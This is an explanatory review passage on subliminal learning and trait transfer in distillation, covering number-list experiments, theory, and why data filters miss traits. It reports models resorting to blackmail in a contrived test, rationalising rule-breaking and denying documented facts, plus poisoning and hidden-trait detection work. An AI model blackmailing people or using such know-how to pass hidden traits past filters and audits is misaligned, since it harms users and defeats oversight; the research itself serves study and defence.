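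The models were tiny by current standards, and all learned from one corpus of English Wikipedia articles. Training the five original and 270 retrained models took about 5,700 GPU-hours, and Dai and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat this with larger ones. Grosse and colleagues found that influential text shared fewer words with the query for larger models, so BM25 might be an even poorer guide to what large models learn from.

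## Traits passed on through data that never mentions them

The influential sentences that Dai and colleagues deleted shared few words with the grammar test, but they were still English sentences, and many had a similar structure to the test's. A model can also acquire a behaviour from text that has nothing recognisable in common with that behaviour. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with lists of numbers and named the effect *subliminal learning*. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates text about something unrelated, and a "student" model fine-tuned on that text then shows the same trait.

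Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is a form of distillation, a common and cheap way to pass on skills. Developers often filter the outputs first, but subliminal learning makes it unclear what such a filter can catch.

### Lists of numbers from a teacher that prefers owls

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a version of the experiment that follows the original recipe:

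1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, thinks about them all the time and should let this show in its answers.
2. The researchers ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. They filter the replies, so that only lists of numbers remain.
4. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on these lists, without the system prompt.
5. They ask this student questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word" and count the answers that contain the animal's name or a synonym.

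The last step is itself a keyword search. It works on the student's answers because, unlike the training data, they contain the word "owl".

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The student may learn more than a one-word answer. One student replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after training on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for cats.

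The size of the effect is hard to judge without controls. Fine-tuning on any data can change a model's answers to open-ended questions, as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out, so comparing the student with the original model isn't enough. A better control is a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a different favourite animal, because only the animal differs. Cloud and colleagues included this control for Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), such students almost never named the target animal, for all but one or two animals. That reproduction confirmed the general finding, with slightly larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes. Its model also named dragons more often before fine-tuning than in the original study.

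The effect is uneven, and some traits do not transfer. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared students of biased teachers with control students in models that also process images. The largest effect was for pandas, in one model and with one way of generating the numbers. The gap between the two groups grew with more training data, but its size varied by animal and model.

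The student doesn't always acquire the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers preferences for 30 different colours and measured how each one changed the student's preference for all 30. The student's preferences for related colours tended to rise together, and sometimes its preference for a related colour rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. An auditor who knew the teacher's favourite colour could still test the student for the wrong one.

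### Why the starting model matters

Subliminal learning rarely occurs when the teacher and student come from different base models, as Conmy (2026) notes in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. This suggests that the lists don't contain a message about owls that any capable model could decode, because such a message should affect students from any base model.

Cloud and colleagues explain the dependence with a theorem about parameters. A simplified version, for a student that learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, goes as follows:

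1. The teacher and student start with the same parameters.
2. A small change Δ_T to the teacher's parameters gives it the trait.
3. This also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each parameter does.
4. The student takes one small gradient step towards those outputs, which changes its parameters by Δ_S = η × JᵀJΔ_T, where η is the learning rate.
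5. The dot product of the two changes is Δ_S · Δ_T = η × ‖JΔ_T‖², which can't be negative.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher acquired the trait through a gradient step, the student's step also moves the student towards the trait, unless the teacher's outputs on the unrelated inputs did not change.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. Its score for answering "owl" is 2a + b, and its score for writing a 7 instead of a 3 is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves a to 0.2 and b to 0.1, so its owl score is 0.5 and its number score is 0.2. A student that learns only to match the number score ends up with a = 0.2 and b = 0. Its owl score is then 0.4, four fifths of the teacher's, although it has trained only on 3s and 7s. If the owl score were instead 2b − a, matching the same number score would lower it to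 −0.2.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments. Chauhan notes in a blog post that it requires a "sufficiently small" learning rate without specifying how small. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the teacher in the recipe above gets its trait from a system prompt, not from a gradient step. A project published by BlueDot in 2026 tested the argument over many steps with small networks that classify handwritten digits. The student copied only the teacher's outputs that don't represent any digit. The gradient for copying them stayed weakly aligned with the gradient for the teacher's trait throughout training.

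*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. If that is right for language models, the theorem can't be the full explanation, because it applies to ordinary gradient descent too. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning, so outside researchers can't tell whether LoRA also explains the results for GPT-4.1.

### What a search for the trait finds

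*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) prints some of the lists from a teacher with a preference for owls. For one list, the teacher received the numbers 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483 with a request for up to ten more. It returned the same five numbers in a different order, then repeated them in another order.

A search of such data for "owl", or for any n-gram in "My favourite animal is the owl", finds nothing, so the share of n-grams found, the Jaccard similarity, the longest shared span and the BM25 score are all zero. Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't help, because a list of numbers is no closer in meaning to owls than to cats. In *Follow the Norm*, by contrast, self-interested vocabulary did carry over from the fine-tuning data to the outputs.

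A tool such as OLMoTrace, which also searches the pretraining data, would find plenty of text about owls. These matches would look convincing, but they can't explain why only one student prefers owls, because the control students started from the same pretrained model. The preference comes from data used after pretraining.

### Is the signal in particular numbers?

The tokens must still carry the signal, because if the owl teacher and a control teacher had written identical lists, their students would differ only by chance. A defender of lexical explanations could therefore argue that researchers have been searching for the wrong words.

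*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur et al., 2025) proposes a version of this in which some tokens are *entangled*, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. "Owl" and "087" are an example, and just putting "087" in the prompt can make a model favour owls. According to Chauhan's post, Zur and colleagues explain that this happens because the last layer represents the two tokens by similar vectors. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.1, a change along the "owl" vector that raises the score of "owl" by 3 also raises the score of "087" by 0.3, which makes "087" about 35% more likely relative to an unaffected number.

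Later work casts doubt on whether entanglement is the whole explanation. If it were, an auditor could compile a dictionary of numbers for each animal and search the training data for them. *Was it owl a dream* describes an attempt to observe entanglement by reading off the model's predictions at each layer. The animal's score rose from layer to layer, but the scores of the supposedly entangled numbers stayed constant. This was one exploratory project, and its author presents the result as a failure to confirm the hypothesis.

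Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, trace the transfer to *divergence tokens*, the roughly 5% to 18% of tokens that occur where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. They found that transfer doesn't need entanglement that holds across all contexts. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the effect.

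Suppose that after a certain list, the owl teacher's most probable next number is 192 and the cat teacher's is 218. That 192 is a divergence token, but the same number elsewhere in the data may not be. A reader who has only the owl teacher's lists can't tell which 192s are divergence tokens, because that depends on what another teacher would have written.

Counting n-grams in both teachers' data wouldn't solve this. If the teachers sample their numbers, and one gives the number 192 a probability of 40% in this context while the other gives it 38%, we would need about 9,300 examples of the context from each teacher for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are 10¹⁵ possible lists of five numbers below 1,000, so most contexts will hardly ever recur.

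In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much learning each number would push the model towards a certain animal. They then trained new copies on the same lists but excluded some numbers from the loss, so the model could read these numbers but didn't learn to predict them. The table shows how often the model named each animal when they excluded the 27% of numbers that pushed it away from that animal most strongly.

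| Animal | Before training | After excluding numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

Excluding random numbers left the rate for elephants at 18% to 21%. Rarely chosen animals such as snakes reached only about 6% to 8%. The influence was spread across many numbers. When Long and Paulo excluded one tenth of the numbers at a time, the rate for elephants rose steadily from 1% to 50%, depending on which tenth they left out.

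A fixed dictionary linking numbers to traits would not have predicted these results, because the numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds or data orders. Estimates from the original model also raised the rate for elephants to only 25% to 28%, much less than estimates from a copy already trained on random numbers. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and don't know why the method works.

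Tracing the effect to tokens therefore supports a statistical explanation but not a lexical one. If the explanation were lexical, someone could find the shared wording by comparing the training data with the output, without running the model. Here they would also need the model, because the same number can increase a model's preference for elephants in one training run and not in another.

### Traits that survive filtering

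Most distillation uses a teacher's answers to ordinary questions rather than number lists. Filters often fail on those answers too, though apparently for different reasons.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) studied unwanted traits of Gemini 3 Flash, including doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the model's base version on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. Both traits appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's original data. The prompts were the same, so the difference must have come from the answers.

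For 734 of the prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect on the student's doubts about the year, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's removed the doubts. The same two changes to 540 prompts that involved role-play had the same effects on blackmail.

Conmy got a similar result with open models, using Gemma 4 31B as the teacher and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as the student. The teacher chose blackmail almost every time in one version of the scenario. The intervention covered the 844 role-play prompts in a set of 20,000.

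| Training of the student | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by another model | 8.7% |

Google DeepMind found that Gemini's answers to the role-play prompts were enough to produce blackmail even when all the other answers came from Olmo's data. A retraining test that only deleted the role-play answers would miss their influence, because the trait seems to have several sources that are each sufficient. Replacing the answers removes one of these sources and also trains the student to respond differently, so its success doesn't show that the original answers were necessary.

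Negative emotion was just as hard to filter out. Conmy trained a base version of Qwen3.5-9B on answers from Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. An automated judge first removed 1,011 of the 20,000 answers for showing any negative emotion. The trained model still averaged 0.68 on a ten-point distress scale, more than a control model trained on a Llama model's answers. Combining several passes of the judge removed 1,988 answers but lowered the score only to 0.63.

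For political censorship, Conmy removed every Qwen answer that a classifier flagged as sensitive, which came to only four in 20,000. A student trained on the remaining answers still denied about 35% of documented facts that are sensitive in China, compared with 1% for the untrained Llama model. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5%.

Subliminal learning probably isn't the cause, because the teachers and students came from different base models. Google DeepMind considers other explanations, such as that filters may miss mild versions of a trait, or that the student may infer a whole personality from the teacher's answers. Conmy ruled out one form of the second explanation, in which the student expresses distress because it identifies as Gemma. After a keyword filter removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names,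 the Qwen student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much distress.

A teacher model's traits don't always transfer to its students. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on financial reasoning generated by a teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls, but the students stayed at the level of the untrained model. The narrow subject of the training data may explain why this result differs from Conmy's. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that promotes its own distilled models in the same article.

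In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), the teacher model had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised breaking a rule against them. Student models learned to do the same, even from dilemmas in which the rules allowed either option. A filter for rule-breaking would keep all the data from those dilemmas, although the teacher's way of arguing is still in the text.

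### Comparing gradients with GradDiff

A trait that isn't visible in the training text might still be detectable from changes in the model's activations, which are its internal values while it processes a text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations before and after fine-tuning. The differences on the first few tokens of random text can reveal what the fine-tuning was about.

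*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for traits in the weights. One teacher generates several datasets, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy similarly, whereas a skill should matter more for some datasets than for others. Suppose three copies move by 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 along one direction in the space of weights, and by 0, 5 and 1 along another. The average is 2 in both directions, but the variances are 0.007 and 4.7, so the first direction is the better candidate for a trait. A harmless habit, such as a formatting style that appears in all the datasets, would presumably also produce a low variance.

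Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) introduced GradDiff in *GhostBusters* as a method meant to identify an unknown trait from the training data. They tested it on an existing research dataset with poisoned and clean versions. GradDiff compares the gradients of the two versions, whereas a rival method, ActDiff, compares activations.

Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, reports that the hidden traits concerned the UK, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin, and that GradDiff's labels were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, respectively. GradDiff thus found the right subject each time, although none of its labels included an attitude towards it. ActDiff's labels were less clearly related to the traits.

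The labels also suggest that this data contained more lexical clues than lists of numbers do. Comparing word counts in the two versions might also have revealed one such clue, the British spelling. Conmy raises a similar doubt, that the dataset's filters may have missed indirect associations, such as "fish and chips" with Britain.

Rosser and colleagues also tested ways to remove a known trait. Without any intervention, the student mentioned the subject in 63% of its answers. Replacing the 1% of documents that their best method selected lowered this to 31%, compared with 54% for documents chosen by a language model and 61% for random ones. Replacement generally worked better than deletion, partly because it adds clean data.

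The methods took a lot of compute, and Rosser and colleagues describe their test as unrealistically favourable. The same model served as teacher and student, and every poisoned document had a clean counterpart. Their preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed. A developer who distils another company's model usually has no version of that teacher without the trait, so they have no clean answers to use when comparing gradients.
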